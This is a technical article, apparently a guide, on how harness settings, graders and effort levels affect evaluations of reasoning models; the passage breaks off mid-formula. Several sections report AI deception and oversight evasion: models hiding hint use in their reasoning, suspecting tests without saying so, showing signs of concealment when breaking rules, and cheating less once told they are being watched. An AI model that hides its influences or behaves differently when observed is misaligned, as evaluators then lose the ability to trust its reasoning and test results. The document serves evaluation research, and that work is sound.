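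Results for other models show that an evaluator cannot assume that preserving reasoning between turns is harmless, or correct a score afterwards by adding a few points. Anthropic says that preserving thinking blocks never harms Claude's performance, which may be true of Claude. Li and colleagues propose running 200 tasks once with the reasoning and once without. The margin of error would be nearly 10 points either way, so the test could detect a collapse like Baichuan's but not an effect the size of GPT-5's. A smaller test can easily mislead. On 40 tasks, deleting reasoning seemed to lower GLM-Z1-32B's score by 10 points, but in the full study the same deletion lowered it by 1.3.

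### Steps with no tool call and no answer

An agent can also stall by producing reasoning but no tool call or answer. The output limit applies to each request, so one long stretch of reasoning can use it up in the middle of a task that was going well. Claude's very short empty responses, which typically follow a tool result, also leave the harness without a tool call or an answer.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 may write a short note before a tool call, such as a plan to inspect the logs. OpenAI labels each message with a phase, either "commentary" or "final_answer", and recommends sending the label back with the history. If a harness drops the label, these notes can be mistaken for final answers and the run may end early.

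Even if a model stalls on only 1% of steps, about 39% of 50-step runs will include at least one stall. The harness can respond by ending the run, prompting the model to continue or asking it to submit an answer, and this choice can affect a large share of the results.

The simplest rule is to end the run, and its effect depends on how the benchmark scores the run. BFCL checks the final state of the tools and files, so a model that had already made the right changes could pass without a closing message. The same run would get zero on a benchmark that scores a submitted answer.

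Prompting the model to continue recovers runs that ended by accident, but like other retries, it favours the models that stall most often. Some BFCL turns also require the model to make no tool call, for instance when the function it needs is missing. A harness that urges the model to proceed whenever it makes no tool call could push it into a wrong call after it had correctly stopped.

A prompt to continue can also erase the reasoning the model needs, because it starts a new turn if the harness sends it as a user message. Claude Haiku 4.5 then loses all its earlier reasoning, and GPT-5.5 presumably does too under OpenAI's default. Newer models that keep reasoning across turns would still have their plan, so the same prompt may help them more.

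Asking an agent to submit is like forcing a model to answer a single question. It suits tasks in which a partial result has some value, but the model may submit a guess when two more steps would have given it the answer. A harness could combine the rules by prompting the model to continue once or twice and then asking it to submit. The score would then depend on the number of prompts as well as their wording.

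The evidence that the wording of a prompt to continue matters is indirect. Liu and colleagues added a few instructions about multi-turn tasks to BFCL's standard system prompt, and the scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B rose substantially. For Qwen3-4B, the gain was at least comparable to the usual gain from further training. A prompt to continue is also an instruction about when to act and when to stop, so it could plausibly have a similarly large effect. Evaluators should record the prompt's exact text and how many times each model received it.

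### Limits and warnings for the whole run

Many harnesses limit the steps, tokens or time for the whole run as well as for each response. Such a limit can change how much keeping or dropping reasoning affects the success rate. Qwen3-8B succeeded after 410 tool calls in a run that dropped its reasoning, and after 6 in a run that kept it. A limit of 100 calls would have made only the first run fail. Li and colleagues found almost no difference in this model's success rate between the two settings, but a tighter limit might have produced one.

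A limit on total tokens can work in the opposite direction, because the harness sends the history again at every step. Suppose each step adds $r$ tokens of reasoning and $v$ tokens of tool calls and results. If the harness keeps everything, the amount it has resent after $n$ steps is

$$(r + v) \times \frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

If each step produces 1,000 reasoning tokens and 200 other tokens, a 20-step run resends 228,000 tokens in total when the harness keeps the reasoning and 38,000 when it drops the reasoning. A run limit of 200,000 tokens that counts resent text would stop the first run before it finished, but not the second.

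This calculation assumes that the model takes the same steps either way, which it often won't. When Wang, Luo and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the reasoning, total token use fell by 60%, but when they deleted 20%, it fell by only 44%. Even small deletions changed what the model did next, and therefore how long the run was.

A harness can show the model how much of its allowance remains, so that the model can stop exploring and submit what it has before the allowance runs out. These warnings make the test fairer if real users would also give them, but a model that reacts too early may abandon work it had time to finish. All the models in a comparison should therefore get the same warnings at the same points.

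If the harness gives the warning by updating a running total in the system prompt, it edits text that comes before all the reasoning. This can cause the API to discard that reasoning on GPT-6.2 and can cause an error on the newest Claude models. Adding the warning at the end of the conversation avoids both problems, although a separate user message would start a new turn.

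## Evaluations that grade the reasoning itself

Some safety evaluations score the reasoning as well as the answer. They check whether the model worked through harmful details before refusing, planned to mislead the user, or suspected it was being tested. A model can do any of these and still give an ordinary final answer, so the score depends on how much of the reasoning the grader can see.

### How a grader scores reasoning

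The grader is usually another language model. It receives the question, the reasoning, often the answer, and a rubric, which is a list of questions or a scale with each level described. It returns a label or a number for each item.

In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) had two graders, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, score the reasoning and the answer separately. Each grader gave a score from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe) on twenty principles, such as physical harm and privacy. The study averaged the two graders' scores and counted a text as unsafe if its average on any principle reached 4. Three people also scored 80 samples, and the graders agreed with them at least as well as the people agreed with one another. Both graders were among the fifteen models tested, so each scored some of its own responses.

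What a grader can find depends on what it receives:

| Grader receives | Harmful content | Plan to deceive | Suspicion of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | Can find details that the answer leaves out | Can compare the plan with what the model told the user | Can count explicit mentions |
| Summary | Can find the topic but may miss the details | Can find the plan only if the summariser kept it | May miss a passing remark |
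| Nothing | Can score only the answer | Can only check the answer against other evidence | Can find it only if the answer mentions it |

A grader needs the option to give no score when the reasoning is missing. If it must answer yes or no, it will probably mark an empty text as harmless, and a model with hidden reasoning would then get a perfect result. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), an evaluation of reasoning models by the Chinese research institute BAAI, let its grader answer "N/A", so the number of responses used to calculate each rate varied.

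No published study appears to have graded the same responses from both the raw reasoning and a provider's summary, so there is no public estimate of how much summaries change these scores. Researchers could run such a study on an open-weight model by having another model summarise its reasoning, although a provider's summariser might leave out different things. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a suitable rubric, which scores legibility (whether a person can follow the text) separately from coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed). A summary could easily score well on legibility but badly on coverage.

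### Harmful content in the reasoning and in the answer

Li, Hou and colleagues call a response a leak if the reasoning is unsafe but the answer is safe, and an escape if the reasoning is safe but the answer is unsafe. In one leak, a user asked GLM-Z1-9B about poisoning someone's food. The reasoning covered doses and ways to avoid detection, but the answer was a refusal. In one escape, a user asked the same model for recipes that might exist in the video game Half-Life 2. The reasoning covered the game's setting and sorted possible items into categories, but the answer contained usable instructions for making explosives.

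Across about 41,000 prompts per model, average severity was higher in the reasoning than in the answer for all fifteen models, but the differences were tiny. The largest was 0.028 on the five-point scale, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google returns only summaries of Gemini's reasoning, so that figure presumably compares summaries with answers.

The study also counted unsafe texts from three small open-weight models on two sets of about 2,000 prompts:

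| Model | Prompt set | Unsafe reasoning | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Similar sources | 551 | 587 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | Similar sources | 354 | 360 |
| MiMo-7B | Similar sources | 237 | 212 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | New sources | 336 | 425 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | New sources | 598 | 632 |
| MiMo-7B | New sources | 322 | 314 |

In four of the six rows, the answers were unsafe more often than the reasoning, so these results give little support to the idea that reasoning is generally more harmful than answers. The better reason to grade both is that they can fail on different prompts.

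Reasoning and answers can be unsafe at similar rates even when many responses have one safe part and one unsafe part. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used three language models to label responses from two versions each of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, one with its usual safety training and one that researchers had edited to stop it refusing. By majority vote, 46% of the reasoning and 45% of the answers were unsafe. From those totals alone, anywhere from 1% to 46% of responses could be leaks, with unsafe reasoning but a safe answer. An evaluator should therefore report how many responses fall into each combination of safe or unsafe reasoning and safe or unsafe answer.

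FlagEval found a much larger difference, in the opposite direction. Its grader, GPT-4.1 mini, checked responses to 120 harmful prompts:

| Model | Answer gives harmful details | Risky content in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.9% | 6.7% |
| Grok 3 mini | 65.0% | 6.8% |
| Magistral Medium | 63.3% | 49.6% |

The models may have planned in outline and saved the details for the answer. The rubric may also have contributed, because FlagEval describes the second column as harmful content that can appear "even when the answer is safe". A grader could have read this as a cue to look mainly at responses with safe answers. Rates from different rubrics are therefore hard to compare.

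Graders also make more mistakes on reasoning than on answers. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested 18 guardrail models, which flag unsafe text, and 14 did worse on reasoning. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a model flags most unsafe texts and few safe ones. The best model scored 86.1% on answers and 84.3% on reasoning, while WildGuard fell from 69.9% to 59.6%. Developers usually train guardrail models on prompts and answers, not on long reasoning in which a model weighs a request before refusing it.

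A grader that reads only a model's reasoning text can miss a signal present in the model's internal activity. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested whether graders could tell that gpt-oss-20b was about to reveal a secret in its reply. The score is the chance that a case ending in a leak is rated higher than one that does not, so guessing gives 0.5. From the reasoning text with the secret masked, Jev scored 0.60 and GPT-5-nano 0.36. A probe, a small program trained to read the model's internal activity, scored 0.93 on the same tokens. Unlike the two graders, the probe was trained on this task, so better graders might close some of the gap.

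### Cut-off responses in safety tests

A missing answer normally lowers the score in an ability test, but in a harm test it can count as safe. If the grader reads the unfinished reasoning instead, the same response can count as unsafe.

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's email account. With enough tokens, the model names two common methods in its reasoning near token 300, decides near token 600 not to help, and then refuses. With a limit of 400 tokens, the reasoning stops after the two methods and the answer is empty. A grader that sees only the answer marks the response safe, while one that sees the reasoning marks it unsafe because it contains two methods and no refusal.

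Unfinished reasoning can also look safer than the complete response. *HarmThoughts* (2026) describes reasoning under jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round a model's safety training. A model may begin by moving towards a refusal, then justify helping and break the harmful task into steps. A limit that stops the reasoning early would leave only the cautious opening.

The next example extends this to 100 harmful requests. With a high limit, the model gives 20 harmful answers and 80 harmless ones. With a low limit, 30 responses stop during the reasoning, including 12 that would have ended in a harmful answer. A grader that reads the reasoning in those 30 responses flags 25.

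| | High limit | Low limit, empty answers count as safe | Low limit, grader reads unfinished reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Harmless answers | 80 | 62 | 62 |
| Cut-off responses marked harmful | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Harm rate | 20% | 8% | 33% |

The low limit makes the model look either much safer or much more dangerous than it is. If empty answers count as safe, models that reason at length also get better safety scores than they should. The evaluator can avoid both mistakes by reporting 8 harmful answers, 62 harmless ones and 30 missing ones, which puts the harm rate between 8% and 38%.

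A test meant to grade only answers can also produce the 33% if the server runs without a reasoning parser, as in the third run of the pencil question.

Marking unfinished reasoning unsafe is reasonable if the test measures what a user could read and the product displays the reasoning. The user could then read the two methods for getting into the account even if a refusal followed. That label isn't reasonable if the test measures whether the model complies with harmful requests, because the reasoning was cut off before reaching a decision.

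Wu, Chen and colleagues removed responses that lacked either reasoning or an answer. Four models answering 1,993 prompts would produce 7,972 responses, but the dataset has 5,000. The round number suggests they may also have taken a sample, so the difference does not show how many responses were incomplete. The 46% and 45% rates apply only to complete responses.

### Answers that depart from the reasoning

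FlagEval's grader also checked whether each answer differed from the one the reasoning had reached, and whether the reasoning and the answer expressed different levels of certainty. The questions were 41 problems from college courses, about 20 word puzzles and 39 questions about obscure facts. Each model answered every question four times.

| Model | Different answer: courses | Different answer: puzzles | Different answer: facts | Different certainty: courses | Different certainty: puzzles | Different certainty: facts |
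|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 34.7% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 14.5% | 57.9% | 14.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, high effort | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 7.4% | 63.2% | 67.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3.1% | 11.8% | 2.6% | 34.2% | 83.3% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (summaries) | 4.3% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 55.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (summaries) | 2.5% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 46.6% | 2.6% |

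The models' final answers seldom differed from the ones in their reasoning, but they often left out the uncertainty expressed there. On the puzzles, a model might label a solution a guess in its reasoning and then state it as fact in its answer. An evaluator who grades only answers would conclude that the model is overconfident, even though its reasoning included the right caveat.

On the puzzles, the two Gemini models have the highest rates of answers that differ from their reasoning, and they are also the only two that FlagEval marks as graded from summaries. In one case, the summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning ended with a wrong solution, but the model then gave the right answer, which the summary did not mention. The model may have changed its answer at the last moment, or the summariser may have left out the step where it found the right one. Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached 11.8% with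 its full reasoning available, so summaries need not be the cause. The counts are also small, since 14.9% is only about a dozen responses.

The grader also looked for false claims about tools. On the factual questions, 40.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses had summaries that included a claim to have searched the web, although FlagEval had not turned search on. The evaluator could not have identified these claims as false from the reasoning text alone, without knowing which tools the model could use.

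### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Even a log with every reasoning token may omit something that affected the answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested this by adding hints, some of them wrong, to multiple-choice questions. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system and could see the answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it.

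Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For the group of prompts that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% and 19%, respectively. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

In a second experiment, Anthropic rewarded models in training for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

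Newer results vary widely between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models with the same six types of hint. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each type, for 41,832 responses. Among the responses that a hint changed, the share that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The lowest rate for any type of hint was 35.5%, for hints that appealed to consistency.

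Young also searched the reasoning and the answer in each response for keywords acknowledging the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have found about a third as many acknowledgements as one who saw the reasoning.

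These rates also depend on the grader. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 influenced responses gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. A difference of a few points between models, or between Young's results and Anthropic's, is therefore weak evidence that one model reports its influences more fully.

Readable reasoning is evidence of how a model reached its answer, but it is not a complete record. An evaluator learns much more from reasoning that mentions a hint or describes a plan to deceive than from reasoning that does neither. Claude mentioned the hint in only 25% of the responses that a hint affected, so a response that doesn't mention a hint may still have been influenced by one.

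Anthropic points out that its tests were contrived and that the questions were easy enough to answer without much reasoning. On harder tasks, a model may have to write down the steps it depends on, which would make its reasoning more informative.

### Suspicion of testing that never reaches the log

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it in the reasoning and acting on it. A grader that reads the log can count only how often the model mentions the test.

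Those mentions can still change how much an evaluator trusts a result. According to the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's safety report for the model (quoted in Willison, 2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of three scenarios because the model had often written that it suspected a test. The scenarios tested for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. They were so alike that Anthropic expected the model had also suspected a test in the runs where it didn't write so. An outside evaluator who couldn't see the reasoning might have trusted good scores on those scenarios.

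Developers can also check a model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on measuring "unverbalized evaluation awareness". According to *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the card, the model's internal activity indicated that it privately considered it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour. The notes also describe internal signs of concealment when the model broke rules and its written reasoning gave no hint of it. An evaluator who searched only the text would have missed these cases, so a model may suspect a test even if its log never mentions one.

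Written mentions of testing can also increase without a matching increase in suspicion. Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about testing than Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, another page of the same notes, Anthropic attributes this mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model words them.

Measurements of internal activity need interpretation as well. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) describes how Anthropic scored transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice, and 43% of transcripts reached that level. The other 57% could include cases where the model recognised the test but did nothing differently.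 cheema objects that the figure doesn't measure how much the choices changed or in which direction.

Suspecting a test does not always make a model behave better. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, note that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it sees no real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting results. One study found that suspicion written in the reasoning had little effect on the behaviour of open-weight models, while another found that it raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate. In a third, training models on documents about how evaluations work raised their safety scores, even though their reasoning did not mention testing. An evaluator therefore can't correct a safety score by removing the responses that mention a test.

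Outsiders usually can't inspect a closed model's internal activity, but they may be able to arrange better access to its reasoning. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to it for ten business days with its reasoning visible (METR, 2026).

Evaluators without such access can tell the model that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. The method works even when the provider returns no reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often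 a model suspects a test without being told.

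## Comparing scores across models and providers

Identical request settings, which evaluators often use to make comparisons fair, can still produce different conditions because each provider has its own effort levels. Inspect accepts seven levels, from "none" to "max", and converts each one to a setting the provider's interface supports.

### What an effort setting becomes

The table shows what happens to the same Inspect setting on five models, according to the UK AI Security Institute's manual.

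| Setting in Inspect | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Error | Still reasons | Still reasons | Reasoning off | Reasoning off |
| low | low | low | low | low, but runs as high | high |
| medium | medium | medium | medium | high | high |
| high | high | high | high | high | high |
| xhigh | xhigh | xhigh | high | max | high |
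| max | max | max | high | max | high |

An evaluator who set all five models to "medium" would run three of them at a middle setting and the other two at "high". For the Mistral model, every setting except "none" produces the same request, so comparing scores across those settings would measure only the variation between runs.

"High" is the only effort level that all five models receive as the same word, and each company decides what that word means. Google, for instance, publishes no token figures for its levels, according to OpenRouter, and a request at low effort may still use several hundred reasoning tokens.

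Asking a model not to reason is even less reliable. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol return an error. Gemini's Pro models keep reasoning, and Inspect logs a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 and the Fable 5 models reason at their default effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 skips its initial reasoning but still writes short progress notes between tool calls, which Inspect records as reasoning. A table column headed "no reasoning" could include several models that reasoned.

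If the evaluator sets no effort level at all, each provider applies its own default:

| Default effort | Examples |
|---|---|
| none | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
| minimal | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| low | Grok 4.3 |
| medium | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
| high | Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| max | Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 |

Default effort levels also change between versions. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a test of the two on default settings would run the newer model at lower effort than the older one. Grok's default rose from low in version 4.3 to high in 4.5.

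Other settings may not reach the model. GPT-6 Astra rejects any temperature setting, so Inspect drops it with a warning. If an evaluator sets the temperature to zero for every model, that setting will not apply to Astra.

Even with a single open-weight model, the same setting can have different effects on different hosts. If the evaluator sets reasoning effort to "none" for a DeepSeek model, Inspect passes the setting to the host Fireworks, which accepts it. Together AI doesn't accept "none", so Inspect omits it and the default applies. Turning reasoning off there requires a separate switch. Inspect also converts "xhigh" to "max" for DeepSeek's own service but sends "xhigh" unchanged to Together AI.

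### One effort level, two token budgets

Older Claude models, from 3.7 to 4.5, take a thinking budget in tokens instead of an effort level. Software that offers effort levels for these models has to convert each level into a token budget, and OpenRouter and Inspect do this differently.

OpenRouter takes a fixed share of the output limit, which is 50% for "medium". With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the budget is

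$$32{,}000 \times 0.5 = 16{,}000.$$

Inspect's budgets do not depend on the output limit, so "medium" is always 10,000. The table compares the two at the same limit.

| Effort | Budget from OpenRouter | Budget from Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| minimal | 3,200 | 2,048 |
| low | 6,400 | 4,096 |
| medium | 16,000 | 10,000 |
| high | 25,600 | 16,000 |
| xhigh | 30,400 | 32,000 |

At this limit, "medium" on OpenRouter gives the same budget as "high" in Inspect. Inspect passes the effort level through unchanged when it calls a model through OpenRouter, so the same Inspect command could give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a budget of 10,000 tokens when calling it directly and 16,000 through OpenRouter.

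The two methods set the same reasoning budget for "medium" only when the output limit is 20,000. If the evaluator doubles the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 to reduce cut-offs, OpenRouter also doubles the reasoning budget, to 32,000, while Inspect keeps it at 10,000. Any improvement on OpenRouter could then come from the extra reasoning or from the extra room for the answer.

Inspect's reasoning budget can be too large for a low token limit. At medium effort with a limit of 8,000 tokens, OpenRouter's budget shrinks to 4,000, but Inspect's budget of 10,000 exceeds the limit, so the evaluator would have to raise the limit or choose a lower effort. Inspect's "xhigh" budget would take up an entire limit of 32,000.

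Claude models from 4.6 onwards take effort levels directly, so no conversion is needed. But evaluators also lose some control, because Claude 4.7 and later no longer accept a token budget. Gemini 3 models accept a token budget through OpenRouter, but Google converts it to one of its own levels. An evaluator who requests 2,000 reasoning tokens from every model will therefore get a real budget from some and only a rough effort level from others.

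### Three rules for a fair comparison

Evaluators can still hold something equal, and the choice affects which models do well.

| Rule | What it holds equal | Which models it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Same token limit | The most tokens a response can use | Models that reason briefly |
| Each developer's recommended setting | Nothing measurable, but every model runs as its developer intended | Models whose developers recommend long reasoning or special features |
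| Same cost | The money spent | Models with low prices or short reasoning |

A shared token limit is the easiest rule to apply and check. It suits a comparison of what models can do with limited output, but it penalises long reasoning, and the leading model can change with the limit. The same limit may also allow some models more text than others, because each model has its own vocabulary of tokens. These problems are much smaller when the limit is high enough for nearly every response to finish.

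Testing each model at its developer's recommended setting avoids running it in a way nobody would use. But this lets developers choose the test conditions, and they have an interest in the result. A developer may recommend the highest reasoning effort for benchmarks but sell the model mostly at a lower one. Provider defaults are not a safe substitute, since providers also consider speed and price when setting them.

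Many customers care about cost, which already reflects the length of the reasoning. But cost also depends on prices, which can change while the model stays the same. According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, GPT-6.2 Astra is about 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. If the reduction applies equally to all tokens, the newer model can use 25% more tokens for the same money.

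Caching discounts make costs even harder to compare. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, but only $0.40 if the provider has recently processed and cached the same text. The 20-step agent run in the earlier example resent 228,000 tokens of history. At Astra's prices, those tokens would cost about $1.82 without the cache and $0.09 if all of them came from the cache. Two harnesses could therefore report very different costs for the same work.

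Whether Claude Fable 5.2 outscores GPT-6.2 Astra depends on the effort setting. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines several benchmarks into one index. TecStudio reports that Astra scores 62 on the index at $4 a task, and Fable scores 65 at $26.50. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable leads only at "max" effort and that the two tie at 62 at "xhigh".

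So Fable scores higher when each model runs at its best setting, but Astra offers far more performance per dollar. The figures show that the last three points are expensive, but they do not fully settle how the models compare at the same cost. That would require a score for Fable at an effort setting low enough to cost about $4. Epoch AI, a research group with its own combined index, also places the two models level, according to Mowshowitz.

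Developers can choose whichever rule for comparing models suits them. Many of the charts in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 show its models reaching a given score at a much lower price than Claude. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI selected the charts to some extent, and that the two companies' highest scores were similar in most of them.

An evaluator can run each model at several effort levels and report the score and cost at each, so that readers can make the comparison they need without the evaluator picking one rule in advance. For example, the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, plots score against cost per task and connects the points for the same model at different effort levels.

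### ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. The model must work out the rules and the goal by acting, and it scores higher if it needs fewer actions. Each game takes many requests, so what the harness keeps between them can affect the score.

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, called the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests, even though ARC Prize cannot read it. The adapter also compacts long conversations by replacing older material with a shorter version.

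ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both harnesses at every effort level. The costs below are rounded to the nearest $100.

| Effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
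| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The measured effect of effort depends on the harness. Raising effort from low to max adds 45 points on the standard harness but less than one point on the adapter, because there the model already scores close to the maximum at low effort.

The most quoted comparison is between 62.7% for the standard harness at max effort and 99.9% for the adapter at high effort. When both use the same effort level, the gap ranges from 35.9 percentage points at max to 80.5 at low.

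Max effort was the cheapest setting on both harnesses, so an evaluator who lowered the effort to save money would have spent more. The score would also have been lower, except at high effort on the adapter. The adapter cost less than the standard harness at every effort level, and it used 49% fewer tokens across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that were solved on both harnesses.

The "none" row is hard to interpret because Inspect's manual says that OpenAI's API rejects that setting for GPT-6 Astra. If ARC Prize's software omitted the setting instead, the model would have reasoned at its default level, medium. That would explain why the standard score for "none" is close to the score for medium and twice the score for low, but ARC Prize's post does not confirm this.

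Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness. The adapter let the model carry its reasoning from one move to the next. By ARC Prize's definition, the adapter also compacts long conversations, so these two scores cannot show how much each feature contributed to the difference.

The size of the gap differs between models:

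| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) | 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable's second score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model. The table's figures for Astra and Argon match their adapter scores, so Fable's is probably an adapter score too. If so, Fable leads on the standard harness and Astra leads on the adapter. The adapter scores are all within three points of one another near the top of the scale, so they are weak evidence of which model is better. The standard scores are more than 30 points apart.

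The two harnesses came from a dispute over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the official harness. OpenAI objected in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that this harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and cut off the oldest part of a long conversation. OpenAI trains and deploys its models to work with their earlier reasoning, so it built a version of the test that kept the reasoning and summarised old material.

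ARC Prize responded that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had called OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude.

Customers who use OpenAI's tools get the retained reasoning, so scores from the adapter better predict their results. But when each provider uses its own features, the comparison measures those features as well as the models. The standard harness avoids this, but its shared interface affects some models more than others, with Argon apparently losing almost three times as much as Fable.

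ARC Prize now treats the harnesses as measuring different things and has said it will report both scores with labels. This is better than choosing one, provided that people who quote the scores keep the labels, which they often don't. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on the 99.9% score, although ARC Prize had published the 62.7% score the same day. Comparing the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would be even worse, because it would attribute the new harness's effect to the new model. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

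In a third arrangement, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run its own code. The model built maze solvers and other small programs for particular games. ARC Prize describes the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

ARC Prize has also had to decide how much a run may cost. In a series of posts, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had exceeded its testing limit of $10,000 on 55 games, an average of more than $180 a game. ARC Prize planned to set a fixed maximum per game. Like an output limit, such a maximum can stop a model that is still making progress. The later GPT-6 Astra runs all cost more than $17,000, so the $10,000 limit evidently did not apply to them. Comparing a model that was stopped at a spending limit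 with one that was not would be unfair to the first.

ARC Prize verifies scores itself because those reported by developers and other outsiders often differ in the choice of questions, the prompts and other factors. Verification confirms a score under the stated conditions, but it doesn't make scores from different harnesses comparable.

### One open-weight model on different engines

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because the models themselves differ. Running one open-weight model on several engines (the software that runs a model, such as vLLM) removes that difficulty, because the weights are identical.

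*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that in 2026 Pape and others changed only the inference engine, keeping the weights, prompts, sampling method, numerical precision and hardware the same. One reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 percentage points across five engines. The success rate of jailbreak attacks also varied by 8.9 points. Two models run on different engines could therefore differ by several points in a safety comparison because of the engines alone.

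The study traced the differences to the engines' default settings, which an evaluator can correct, and to numerical drift caused by the optimisations that let an engine serve many users quickly.

Drift arises because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 again gives 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Engines add up huge numbers of values in different orders. Usually the difference is too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model outputs, even at temperature zero. Everything after that token may then differ.

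Long reasoning gives this more chances to happen. If each token has a chance $q$ of changing, the chance that a text of $n$ tokens changes somewhere is

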